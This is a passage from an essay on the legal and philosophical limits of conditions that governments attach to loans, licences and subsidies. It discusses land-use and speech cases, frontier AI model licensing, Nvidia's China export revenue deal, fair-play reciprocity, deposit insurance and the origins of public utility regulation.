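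Sullivan would have judges examine a condition that burdens a highly protected liberty, such as speech or religion, as strictly as they would a direct ban. A haulier's freedom to choose his customers isn't such a liberty, so her theory would give the Frosts little help, whereas Epstein's supports them.

Cass Sunstein argued that courts should drop the unconstitutional conditions doctrine altogether. *Why the Unconstitutional Conditions Doctrine Is an Anachronism* (1990) traces it to a period when judges treated the common law of property and contract as the natural state of affairs. They regarded anything the government did beyond that as intervention, and could ask whether it had penalised someone or merely declined to help. But property and contract are also products of law, so a judge who distinguishes a penalty from a withheld subsidy needs a baseline that she can defend on other grounds.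 Sunstein proposed looking at each right separately and asking whether the government had good enough reasons for affecting it in this way.

He was right that no single formula decides these cases, and in practice the courts have moved some way towards his approach. They apply separate tests to conditions on land and on speech, and mostly leave other business conditions to the legislature.

### Nexus and proportionality

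The land cases arise because a council that wants part of someone's property would normally have to buy it. If the owner needs a building permit, the council may be tempted to ask for the land as a condition of the permit.

James and Marilyn Nollan wanted to replace a small beachfront bungalow in California with a larger house. The state's coastal commission agreed on condition that they let the public walk across their beach. The commission was concerned that the new house would block the view of the ocean from the road. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the condition lacked an "essential nexus" with that concern, because letting people already on the beach walk across the Nollans' property would not improve the view from the road. The commission could have limited the height of the house, or even required a public viewing spot on the property.

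A nexus alone may not be enough. Florence Dolan owned a plumbing and electrical supply store on a 1.67-acre plot beside a creek in Tigard, Oregon. She wanted to expand the store from 9,700 to 17,600 square feet and pave a 39-space car park. The city demanded the part of her land in the creek's floodplain, for drainage and a public greenway, and a 15-foot strip next to it for a pedestrian and cycle path. Together these came to about 7,000 square feet, roughly a tenth of the plot.

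In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Court found a nexus for both demands. Paving sends more rainwater into a creek, and a bigger store attracts more traffic, which a cycle path might reduce. But the city also had to show "rough proportionality" between each demand and the effects of Dolan's project. Keeping the floodplain free of buildings would have dealt with the drainage. The city had not explained why the public also needed to walk there, which would mean Dolan lost the right to keep strangers off her land. For the path, the city estimated that the larger store would generate 435 extra trips a day, and said that the path "could" offset some of them. The Court required a finding that the path would offset some of them, or was likely to. The city had to make some effort to measure the effect of this particular project, though not with mathematical precision, and it bore the burden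 of proof.

Later cases applied the tests more widely. Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of his land in Florida and offered to leave the other 11 or so undeveloped. The local water district told him to build on one acre or pay for work on public wetlands miles away, and refused the permit when he declined. The Court held in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) that the tests apply to demands for money as well as land, even when the permit is refused because the owner would not agree to the demand. *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) concerned a $23,420 traffic fee for a permit to put a prefabricated house on a plot in California. The justices held unanimously that a fee is not exempt from the tests merely because a legislature set it. They did not decide whether a fee that applies to a whole class of buildings must be tailored to each one.

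Courts have not generally extended these tests to commercial regulation. In *City of Monterey v. Del Monte Dunes* (1999), the Supreme Court declined to apply rough proportionality even to a refusal of planning permission, and described it as a test for demands that owners dedicate property to public use. A bank or chipmaker that challenges an ordinary business rule usually has to show that the rule has no rational connection to any legitimate aim, and it nearly always loses. So an airline can't challenge Ottawa's pay limits, or their American equivalent, in court on the ground that they are out of proportion to a loan.

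Outside court, the tests are still a good way to judge whether a condition is fair. We can ask what problem the benefit creates or is meant to solve, whether the condition addresses that problem, and how much of the problem the firm must address. A limit on dividends passes easily while a loan is outstanding, because cash paid to shareholders can't be used to repay the lender. A "Buy Canadian" commitment has no link to repayment, but it may serve the loan's wider purpose if that purpose is to support Canadian jobs. The result depends heavily on how broadly the government may describe its purpose, which is a weakness of every nexus test.

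### Paying for speech

Governments often pay people to convey a message, and few people think that a government funding a campaign against smoking must also fund the tobacco industry's reply. The hard cases are conditions that restrict what a recipient says with its own money.

*Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) concerned conditions on federal grants for family planning. Regulations issued in 1988 barred staff in funded projects from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for it, and required the projects to be physically and financially separate from any abortion-related work. The Supreme Court upheld the rules by five votes to four. It reasoned that the government had chosen to fund one activity and not another, and that grant recipients remained free to discuss abortion outside the project.

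The Court reached the opposite result in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), usually called AOSI. Congress had funded organisations fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, on condition that each adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that such a policy would make it harder to work with prostitutes, whose cooperation they needed. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define a programme from conditions that use its money to control speech outside it. He reasoned that an organisation cannot profess a belief while spending public money and disown it on its own time, so this condition also controlled what it said outside the programme. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that a government may reasonably prefer partners who share its aims.

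Under this distinction, Ottawa could forbid an airline to spend its loan on lobbying, but a government bound by the American rule could not forbid the same airline to lobby with its ticket revenue. Because money is interchangeable, a subsidy may still make it easier for the airline to pay its lobbyists, whatever its accounts show. Even so, the distinction leaves the airline able to speak and protects the public's access to criticism of the government from firms that know the government well.

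### What a licence gives

Both speech cases concern government spending. A licence is different because the holder spends its own money on an activity that would be open to everyone if the law did not forbid it.

Suppose a town bans baking bread without a licence, then offers a licence to any baker who gives the town council a tenth of his loaves. Permission to bake is a benefit only because the council passed the ban. If the baker owed something for that permission, the council could ban other trades too, and the more it banned, the more its citizens would owe it. A state that permits what it had forbidden restores a liberty, which by itself is a weak ground for extra duties.

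The US Supreme Court has refused to treat some permissions as government benefits. In *Nollan*, the majority wrote that the right to build on one's own land "cannot remotely be described as a 'governmental benefit'", even though builders need permits. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a scheme to support raisin prices that required growers to give the government part of their crop. In one year the share was 47 percent. The government argued that growers accepted this in return for permission to sell raisins in interstate commerce. The Court replied that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government may "hold hostage".

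The government had relied on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Court let a federal agency disclose health and safety data that pesticide makers had submitted to register their products. Roberts answered that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." The distinction matters because pesticides can poison people who never agreed to the risk, and disclosing what the maker knows about the hazard helps control it. That danger justifies the disclosure requirement, and would justify it even if Congress had imposed it directly on everyone who sells pesticides, rather than in exchange for registration.

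Some licences do give their holders more than a restored liberty. A taxi medallion also kept competitors out, and the Frosts wanted to use roads that other people had paid for. In such cases the state can point to a benefit the holder would not have had without the state, and to people who bore the burden of it. A permissive licence supplies that kind of reason only to the extent that it also benefits its holder in this way and burdens others. Most licences are open to anyone who qualifies and shut out few rivals.

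### Licensing frontier models

These distinctions bear on proposals to license the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discussed licensing the deployment of such models, and perhaps their development, as one way to enforce safety standards. Its 24 authors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though each author did not necessarily endorse every claim. The paper defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Its minimum standards included risk assessments, scrutiny by outside experts, and monitoring after release.

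Such a licence would only permit a developer to do what it could do before the licensing law, so the developer would owe nothing in return. The duties must therefore be justified by the danger of the models, which is reason enough if it is real. In that case, requiring a test for help with biological weapons resembles requiring the pesticide data in *Monsanto*. The comparison is weaker for models that turn out to be harmless, and a definition based on what a model *could* do will cover some of those. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their definition was not precise enough for regulation.

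The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, raises a different difficulty. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined a scheme under which developers would need government approval to train a model, release its weights, or offer access to it over the internet. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, which nobody reads as an expression of ideas.

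Their main precedent is a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein objected to needing a government licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A federal trial court agreed that his software was speech, but the case never produced a binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether software is speech. A court could also treat weights differently, because restricting a model's release restricts what its users can write with it and what others can read. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model, and they advise legislators to assume a high level of protection throughout.

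If the First Amendment does apply, requiring a developer to obtain a licence before release is a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. According to Mark and Scher, such a scheme needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify any refusal. These safeguards would be unnecessary if a court found that the scheme regulated only the time, place and manner of speech, whatever its content. Mark and Scher think a safety licence could satisfy the courts because it targets dangerous conduct, but they concede that today's safety tests mostly examine text, so a judge might well treat a ban on certain answers as a rule about content. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing biological attacks is a strong candidate, but Mark and Scher expect some judges to find the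 risk of losing control of AI too abstract.

Regulators may also struggle to decide promptly. Mark and Scher warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for the pace of AI development. A regulator that takes a year to review each model would create both constitutional and commercial problems, but one that hurries may approve models it has not understood.

The table applies both limits, purpose and rights, to some possible licence terms.

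| Licence term | Connection with the danger | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model for help with biological weapons | Direct | A court may treat it as a rule about content |
| Protect the weights from theft | Direct | Cost, especially for smaller developers |
| Pay into a fund for retraining workers | None with public safety | It needs a separate justification, such as a tax on automation |
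| Stop the model from criticising the government | None | It suppresses speech because of its viewpoint |

The last term would be unconstitutional in almost any form. The government could not defend it by analogy with *Rust*, because the developer is not running a government programme or spending the government's money. The retraining fund may be a good idea, but making it a licence term does not strengthen the case for it.

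### A share of Nvidia's sales to China

The nexus test has a clear result when applied to a deal over the chips that AI developers use. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling certain AI chips to China, citing national security. It said in July that sales could resume, and in August President Trump confirmed that the companies would give the government 15 percent of the revenue. He had first wanted 20 percent (Fortune, 2025). Later that month Nvidia's chief financial officer said that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment, and the company warned in a filing that any such request might lead to litigation (Fortune, 2025).

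The purpose of the controls was to keep militarily useful computing power from China. A chip in a Chinese military data centre does the same work whether or not Nvidia has shared its revenue with the US Treasury, so the payment does not make an unsafe sale safer. If a sale is safe, there is no security reason to withhold the licence. A defender could say that the payment reduces sales by raising the price, or that it compensates the public for any remaining risk. But the government also earns more by approving more sales, which gives it a reason to weaken the controls.

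The arrangement also does badly on proportionality. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful chip, in return for a 25 percent share. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress a year later that Trump began at 50 percent, Huang suggested 15, and Trump settled on 25, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Nothing in that account is as serious an attempt to measure harm as Tigard's estimate of 435 car trips.

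Courts are unlikely to apply the land-use tests to export licences, so the main legal objections rest on the Constitution, which forbids taxes on goods "exported from any State", and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which forbids fees for processing export licence applications. The government might defend the payment as a user fee for licensing, but Maginative's *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue* pointed out that 15 percent of revenue is unlike any ordinary user fee. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence of a harbour charge of only 0.125 percent of an export's value, because the value of cargo is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a harbour.

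The administration then changed the form of the charge. According to Dawn's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, a White House official said the government would collect the 25 percent as an import tax when chips made in Taiwan entered the United States for a security review on their way to China. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff under a 1962 statute that allows tariffs for national security. Jacobs notes in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips* that chips used in American data centres are exempt.

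A tariff has a firmer legal basis than a private understanding, but this one is still poorly connected to its stated purpose. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* reports that the administration said the tariff would encourage domestic chipmaking and reduce reliance on foreign supply. Yet it spares the foreign chips that American data centres rely on and taxes those leaving the country. HotHardware described it as effectively a levy on exports. Other terms of the same policy are much more closely connected to their purpose. An independent laboratory must test the chips, and the exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply.

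Few of the chips seem to have reached China. In July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that shipments so far were very small, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The first limited deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia said in a filing that month that the Chinese government had also restricted some of the sales, according to *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (The Korea Times, 2026). Files released in November showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese firms, Cameron reports, but by early December Nvidia appeared to be reconsidering the sales.

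Huang told the lawmakers that access to China was "a big gift", and that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25 percent on its more advanced Blackwell chips too. Nvidia can't get an export licence from anyone else, and it would keep three-quarters of the revenue. Epstein's haulier would have accepted the condition placed on it for the same reasons, so Nvidia's willingness to pay isn't evidence that the charge is justified.

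## The view that a firm owes something in return for public support

Suppose the Canadian government had lent money to the airline Flair on the sole condition that it be repaid, and Flair had then paid its owners a large dividend. Flair would have broken no promise, but many taxpayers would feel that it had taken advantage of them. On the reciprocity view, their complaint would be reasonable because Flair owed the public more than repayment. The best-developed account of such obligations comes from a long philosophical debate about why citizens should obey the law.

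### Fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed the principle of fair play in 1955. When people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict their liberty, he argued, those who follow the rules have a right to "a similar submission from those who have benefited by their submission". John Rawls gave a fuller version in 1964, describing a just scheme that benefits all its members but works only if nearly all of them cooperate. Each member must give something up to cooperate, and one who stops can still enjoy the benefits while the others continue. Rawls held that anyone who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme must do his part.

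*The Principle of Fair Play* (Simmons, 1979) gives the example of a neighbourhood that bans watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure. Even if half the residents could water their lawns without lowering the pressure, a resident who breaks the ban takes advantage of the neighbours who obey it. The wrong is exploiting their restraint, so a defender of the principle doesn't have to show that the free-rider did any damage.

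Robert Nozick rejected the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks us to imagine neighbours who find a public address system and draw up a rota, under which each adult spends one day playing records, reading the news and telling funny stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thought you had no duty to take it, since you might prefer no entertainment to a year of it in exchange for a day's work. He argued that if the principle did create such a duty, any group could oblige you to repay favours you never asked for.

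Simmons replied that the principle covers only people who have accepted a benefit. A person accepts a benefit by trying to get it and succeeding, or by taking it willingly and knowingly. If a mad doctor kidnaps you and injects you with a drug that makes you cleverer, you have received a benefit without accepting it. In another example, Jones angrily refuses to join his neighbours' plan to dig a well, but takes water from it every night. On Simmons's view, Jones owes a share of the work even though he never consented to the scheme.

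This distinction makes the principle defensible, but the principle then applies to few ordinary citizens. Most benefits of government, such as police patrols and national defence, are what Simmons calls "open", meaning that nobody can avoid them without great inconvenience. To accept an open benefit, a person has to know that other people's cooperation provides it and think it worth the burdens that come with it. Many citizens barely notice these benefits, and others think the burdens are too great. Simmons concluded that fair play gives very few citizens a duty to obey the law, and perhaps none. Rawls himself came to think that most citizens have no general obligation to obey, only a natural duty to support just institutions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007).

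### Firms that ask for help

A company that applies for a government loan is much more like Jones than like Nozick's neighbour. Simmons contrasts police patrols, which protect everyone in the area, with the special protection that a frightened householder can request. The householder fully accepts the benefit because she sought it. An airline's managers likewise apply for a loan and negotiate its terms, knowing that taxpayers are providing the money. If they think the loan costs too much, they can do without it far more easily than a citizen can do without national defence.

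Lobbying is even better evidence of acceptance, because a firm that pays lobbyists to win a tariff on its rivals' goods clearly wants the tariff. The principle of fair play is also most useful in these cases, because a firm that lobbied for a tariff or a liability cap has usually promised nothing in return, so any duty it owes the public must come from something other than consent. A borrower, by contrast, has signed a contract, and that promise already explains most of what it owes.

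Some firms receive public support without asking for it. In October 2008 the US Treasury pressed nine large banks to take public capital together, and the chairman of Wells Fargo objected. A bank that took the money only because of that pressure received a benefit without clearly accepting it. WestJet gained from Canada's fuel tax suspension just by buying fuel as usual. A firm may even profit from a tariff it argued against. In such cases, Simmons's test counts against any special debt. Lobbying by an industry's largest company does not make every firm in the industry a debtor.

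Passing the acceptance test may not be enough, however. Hart and Rawls wrote about people who cooperate, and Simmons insists that a cooperative scheme requires some common plan or purpose. Taxpayers don't meet to fund an airline, and they would face penalties if they refused to pay, so they are not much like neighbours who dug a well together. A defender can appeal to a looser principle, that a firm owes something to people who bore a burden for its sake if it knew about the burden and sought the benefit. This principle seems right, but it gives up part of Hart's argument. In his scheme, beneficiaries have to follow the rules because the others are following them too, whereas taxpayers have not accepted limits on their own pay or dividends for the airline's sake.

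### What the debt consists of

A firm might repay the public with money, a share of its profits, access to what it makes, or some government control over its conduct. Reciprocity most directly supports repayment in money. Suppose an airline borrows $100 million from the government at 3 percent when a bank would have charged 8 percent. The loan saves it $5 million a year. If the airline pays the government an annual fee of $5 million, it has returned the whole gain. Reciprocity would let the government ask the airline to fly an unprofitable route instead of paying the fee, but not to do both, because the airline would then be repaying the same benefit twice.

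A share of profits makes sense where the public took a risk. A government that would bear the loss if a firm failed can reasonably claim some of the gain if it succeeds. The US Treasury took warrants from airlines on this reasoning. Access to an invention makes sense where public money paid for it. Taxpayers who funded the research on a drug may fairly object if its maker charges them a monopoly price.

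Control is harder to justify than repayment. If I owe my neighbour $500, he can ask for the money, but he can't choose my job. Banks do restrict what their borrowers can do, but only by prior agreement and mostly to protect repayment. A government that wants to limit executive pay in return for its support therefore has to explain why the firm owes compliance with that limit in particular, which it can't do by pointing to the size of the debt.

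Philosophers have had the same dispute about citizens. Jiafeng Zhu argues that fair play may require a person who benefits from a shared scheme to give something back without requiring her to follow its rules. Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, discusses a runner named John who benefits when his neighbours clean the local walkways every Saturday. John won't join them, but he bakes them cakes each week that they enjoy very much, so he seems to owe them nothing more.

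In *Playing Fair and Following the Rules*, Tosi (2016) answers that the cooperators have given up the freedom to choose how they contribute, so someone who repays in his own way claims more freedom than they have. That person enjoys a benefit that exists only because others follow the rules, and the scheme would collapse if everyone repaid in their own way. This is a good reply where the others are following a rule. It would apply to a fishing company that ignores a catch limit and donates to a school instead. The reply is weaker for a subsidised airline, because the taxpayers contributed money and the airline can too.

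Klosko instead thinks that a provider who can withhold a benefit may decide what to accept in return, because the other person can turn down the deal. His example is a shared supper at which a guest would rather play the cello than bring a dish. The hosts may say no, and she can stay at home. This argument supports a government's terms only if it announces them before it lends, while the firm can still refuse.

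Klosko also describes two ways a demand for repayment can be unfair. It may burden the recipient more than the benefit was worth, or the providers may decide its form without consulting the recipient, as when neighbours trim the trees on Clara's street and then tell her to paint the firehouse red. A firm would be in much the same position as Clara if it received a liability cap without terms and was given a list of new duties some years later. But if the firm had lobbied for the cap, it could hardly complain that nobody consulted it about the benefit.

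### When protection removes a reason to be careful

Politicians who defend strict rules for a protected industry often say that the industry owes the public good behaviour. Sometimes they could make a better argument that doesn't depend on a debt. Firms take care partly because, if they don't, injured people may sue them, lenders may charge them more, and they may even have to close. When the state shields a firm from these pressures, the state may need to use regulation to encourage the care that lawsuits or the fear of failure encouraged before.

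Suppose an accident at a plant would do $1 billion of harm, but the law caps the owner's liability at $100 million. Nuclear liability limits work this way on a larger scale. A safety system costing $5 million would cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point. It would save the public $10 million in expected harm but save the owner only $1 million in expected damages, so the owner will not buy it. Without the cap, an owner with enough assets to pay the full damages would buy it. A rule requiring the safety system restores the precaution that the cap removed.

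This argument can justify regulation where reciprocity does not, and the reverse. If the owner paid the Treasury the full value of the cap every year, that would settle any debt, but the plant would still lack its safety system. The cap also weakens the owner's incentive whether the owner accepted it or fought it. A cash grant that leaves the firm's incentives unchanged may create a debt, but there is no weakened incentive for regulation to make up for.

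This argument applies only to the risks that the protection affects, so a liability cap for accidents does not justify a rule about executive pay unless the pay encourages accidents. It also assumes that the threat of liability made the firm more careful before the cap. If the plant's owner had assets of only $100 million, bankruptcy would already have limited what victims could recover, and the statute would have changed very little. A safety rule might still be a good idea, but because the plant is dangerous, not because its owner has a privilege. A state that dislikes the effects of a cap can also repeal it instead of regulating the firm.

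### Bank charters and deposit insurance

American banks receive a great deal from the government. A charter lets a bank take deposits from the public. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures those deposits, normally up to $250,000 for each depositor at each bank, and a bank short of cash can borrow from the central bank. Congress created deposit insurance in 1933 to stop runs, in which worried depositors rushed to withdraw their money and could bring down sound banks along with bad ones. But the insurance also leaves insured depositors with little reason to care how their bank invests.

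A simple example shows the effect on risk-taking. A bank has $100 million to lend, $90 million from depositors and $10 million from shareholders. For simplicity, it pays no interest on deposits. A safe set of loans will be worth $102 million at the end of the year. A risky set has an even chance of being worth $120 million or $70 million. That averages $95 million, so the risky set is a bad investment overall.

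| Average result, in $ millions | Safe loans | Risky loans, insured deposits | Risky loans, uninsured deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the loans | 102 | 95 | 95 |
| Left for shareholders | 12 | 15 | 5 |
| Cost to the insurer | 0 | 10 | None |

With insurance, the shareholders prefer the risky loans. They keep $30 million if the loans do well, and if the loans do badly they lose only their stake, while the insurer pays depositors the missing $20 million. Uninsured depositors who understood the risk would demand $110 million in the good case to make up for getting back only $70 million in the bad one. That would leave the shareholders with $5 million on average, so they would choose the safe loans.

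A capital rule, which sets how much of a bank's funding must come from shareholders, can correct the incentive. If shareholders supplied $30 million and depositors $70 million, shareholders would end up with $25 million on average from the risky loans and $32 million from the safe ones. The insurer could instead charge $10 million extra for the risky loans, but only if it could tell in advance which loans the bank would make. It usually can't, so regulators also inspect banks and restrict some of their activities.

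Some of banks' legal duties have nothing to do with risk. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, regulators must assess how well banks meet the credit needs of the communities where they operate, including poorer neighbourhoods. Deposit insurance didn't cause banks to neglect those neighbourhoods, so the argument from lost discipline can't explain this duty. On the reciprocity view, a bank should give everyone around its branches access to its services in return for the public's backing of its deposits.

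| Duty | As a return for support | As a replacement for lost discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Pay insurance premiums | Yes, as the price of the guarantee | Yes, if riskier banks pay more |
| Raise enough money from shareholders | Weak, since it repays nobody | Yes |
| Serve poorer neighbourhoods | Yes | No |
| Lend without racial discrimination | Not needed, since the law covers all lenders | Not needed, for the same reason |

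Bankers can answer the claim about poorer neighbourhoods by pointing out that their premiums pay for the insurance. That answer is weaker if the premiums are too low. From 1996 to 2006 most American banks received this valuable guarantee without paying any premium, because the insurance fund had reached its target size.

The insurance fund is also unusually close to the kind of scheme Hart had in mind. Banks pay into a common pool, and when one fails at great cost, the others may have to pay more. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank collapsed in 2023, the FDIC charged other banks, mostly large ones, to recover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors. A bank that let its capital run down and offered to fund a literacy programme instead would be claiming a freedom that the other banks had given up. Here Tosi's argument does support control over conduct, though the bank owes the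 duty mainly to other banks.

*The Finance Franchise* (Hockett and Omarova, 2017) argues that banks receive something much larger than insurance. When a bank lends someone $10,000, it adds $10,000 to her account, and no saver has to give up that sum first. The paper rejects as false the textbook account, in which banks collect scarce savings and pass them on to borrowers. Other people accept the borrower's balance as money largely because the state stands behind it. Hockett and Omarova's *Central Banking and Finance* compares the arrangement to a franchise in which the public is the franchisor and banks are the outlets, licensed to dispense the public's "full faith and credit" and earning profits from that public resource.

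Comparing banks to franchise outlets is useful, but it combines two arguments that are often confused. A restaurant chain charges its outlets a royalty in return for the use of its name. It also inspects their kitchens, because one bad outlet can damage the name, and an outlet that doesn't bear the full cost of its own failures will take too little care, much like an insured bank. Neither argument settles whether the public may direct bank lending towards, say, clean energy. A chain can tell its outlets what to cook because they agreed to this by contract, while banks accepted their charters on the terms of existing law. Banks may also owe the public less than it contributed, because competition may pass part of the franchise's value on to customers through cheaper loans.

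In a *Seattle University Law Review* article, Hockett and Omarova apply the same idea to the history of company charters. They argue that American corporate law gradually abandoned the view of a charter as a franchise, while bank regulation kept it because of banks' special role as public franchisees. Their argument is stronger on this point than the general concession theory of the corporation, because a bank receives a selective benefit that a furniture company does not.

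### Conditions on industrial subsidies

In *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities* (2023), the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Dani Rodrik apply the idea of a return for public support to industrial subsidies. They use the word "condition" more narrowly than lawyers do. If an export subsidy leads a firm to export more, they don't count that as a condition, because the subsidy already pays for it. A condition requires something further that the firm would normally regard as a cost, such as training workers.

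They sort conditions by the behaviour each targets. Some secure access to a product at a fair price, as in the UK government's deal with Oxford and AstraZeneca over their Covid-19 vaccine. Others direct firms towards a social goal, as when the German public bank KfW offered cheap loans and debt relief for energy-efficient building. Profit-sharing conditions give the state royalties or shares, as in Israel's support for high-tech research. Reinvestment conditions require firms to put profits back into things like research or training, or to invest in a particular region, which Italy and the UK have both asked of subsidised firms.

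Conditions also differ in whether officials fix them in advance or negotiate them with each firm, in how the two sides share losses and gains, and in whether anyone can measure compliance. The American chip grants combine several types of condition. Companies can't spend the grants on dividends or share buybacks, and those with large projects must pay the government part of any returns well above what they forecast. Sharing these returns also discourages a company from understating its expected profits to win a bigger grant, since it would have to hand back part of the difference.

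Mazzucato and Rodrik's case for profit-sharing rests on the risks that governments take. Suppose a state lends $10 million to each of ten new companies. Nine fail, and the tenth grows until it is worth $200 million. If the state gets back only its $10 million and some interest, taxpayers lose almost $90 million while the surviving company's owners make a large profit. A half share in the company would have covered all ten loans. This is a good reason to negotiate a stake at the start, but a poor reason to demand one later from a company that borrowed on ordinary terms, because its investors never had the chance to price the claim. Taxes and the spread of new knowledge also bring some of the gain back to the public, as Mazzucato and Rodrik partly acknowledge when they describe such spillovers as a return to society.

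Critics of conditional subsidies say that governments attach unrelated aims to them. Suppose a chip factory costs $90 million more to build in Ohio than in Taiwan, and Washington offers the company $100 million to build it in Ohio. The company is then $10 million better off choosing Ohio. If officials also require a nursery, a training centre and cleaner suppliers, at $5 million each, the extra $15 million makes Taiwan the better choice, and Ohio loses the factory. Officials could raise the grant to cover the extra cost, but the public might get a nursery more cheaply by building it directly.

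The size of a grant is a bad measure of what a firm owes. In the same example, $90 million of the $100 million only offsets the cost of doing what the government wanted. The company gains $10 million, and reciprocity can't justify asking for more than that in return. A firm that would have built in Ohio anyway gains the whole $100 million, so it owes far more.

Mazzucato and Rodrik themselves warn that a "shopping list" of conditions can stifle innovation. They want governments to set a goal and let firms decide how to meet it. In an article for the IMF (2024), Mazzucato gives the example of requiring property developers to meet strict net-zero standards but letting them choose between timber and low-carbon concrete. Some governments now let firms choose from a menu of ways to comply, though Reid notes that there is little evidence so far on how well this works. Such flexibility makes each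 condition less costly for firms to meet, but it doesn't help officials decide how many aims one subsidy can serve.

Some advocates think a single subsidy can serve several aims. Estevez (2023), in *Multi-Solving, Trade-Offs, and Conditionalities in Industrial Policy*, defends the practice, provided that officials say openly which goals they are giving up for others. The US Commerce Department, for example, asked companies seeking large chip grants to submit plans for workers' child care. In a town with few nurseries, a factory may be unable to hire the parents it needs, so child care becomes part of the cost of making chips there. Critics can rightly call child care an unrelated aim in a city with plenty of nurseries.

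## The view that duties follow from market power and public dependence

Suppose a family builds the only bridge across a river, on its own land and with its own money, and a town grows up on the far bank. If the family then charges $50 a crossing, or turns away people it dislikes, the townspeople have a serious complaint, because they need the bridge and have no other way across. Reciprocity can't explain this complaint, since the family sought nothing from the state and so owes nothing in return.

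The public utility tradition builds on complaints like this one. A public utility provides an essential service, and the law requires it to serve all comers at regulated prices. On this view, its duties come from its position in the market, as the innkeeper's did, even if the state did nothing to put it there. American judges disagreed for almost sixty years about whether such duties could apply without the state's help.

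### The grain elevators of Chicago

In the 1870s Chicago was the largest grain market in the world. Grain from seven or eight western states passed through the city's elevators on its way to the Atlantic coast. These were warehouses between the river harbour and the railway tracks, where steam machinery lifted the grain into bins. Each could hold from 300,000 to a million bushels. Nine firms controlled all fourteen elevators. Every year they agreed on their storage prices and published them in the newspapers in January.

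Illinois capped those prices in 1871 at 2 cents a bushel for the first thirty days and half a cent for each fifteen days after that. Munn & Scott, who ran the Northwestern Elevator, had charged 2 cents for the first twenty days and half a cent for each ten days after that. Storing 1,000 bushels for sixty days cost $40 at the old rates and $30 under the cap. The firm kept its old prices and did not get the licence the law required, and a court fined it $100.

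Munn & Scott had built their grain elevator in 1862 with their own capital, and argued that Illinois's cap on storage charges deprived them of property without due process of law. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them. Chief Justice Morrison Waite relied on Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, who had written that a wharf owner could normally charge whatever his customers would pay, but had to keep his charges reasonable if everyone had to use his wharf, either because the Crown had licensed no other or "because there is no other wharf in that port". The second condition requires no government grant. Waite thought the elevators met it, since they stood in the "gateway of commerce" and took a toll from everyone who passed. In his view, these facts gave the public an interest in the elevators even without the Illinois constitution's declaration that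 they were public warehouses.

Justice Stephen Field dissented. He agreed that a state could regulate the prices of a firm it had given a special right, because the firm implicitly agreed to regulation when it accepted the grant. "When the privilege ends, the power of regulation ceases," he wrote. But Munn & Scott had received no privilege, and in his view they were no more public warehousemen than a tailor was a public tailor. He also warned that Waite's reasoning would let a legislature fix every rent in the state, since the public has a greater interest in houses than in grain storage.

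One of Waite's own precedents gives Field some support. In an 1810 English case, the London Dock Company had the only warehouses in London where importers could store wine before paying duty on it. Lord Ellenborough argued from reciprocity that anyone who takes the benefit of a monopoly "must, as an equivalent," serve the public on reasonable terms. But an overcharged wine merchant is just as badly off if the monopoly comes from geography rather than an act of Parliament.

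Field's point about rents is a good objection to Waite's language. Waite wrote that property acquires a public interest when its use affects "the community at large", and that describes almost any large business. It is a weaker objection to the decision, because the case concerned grain warehouses whose owners agreed on their rates each year, which Chicago's landlords did not do.

### From grain to milk

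The U.S. Supreme Court kept Waite's broad language but gradually gave less weight to the facts that had made it reasonable. It upheld New York's cap on elevator charges in *Budd v. New York* (1892). Then in *Brass v. North Dakota* it found no substantial difference between Chicago's elevators and North Dakota's, even though about six hundred elevators stood along a single railway line in North Dakota and the defendant had two competitors at his own station.

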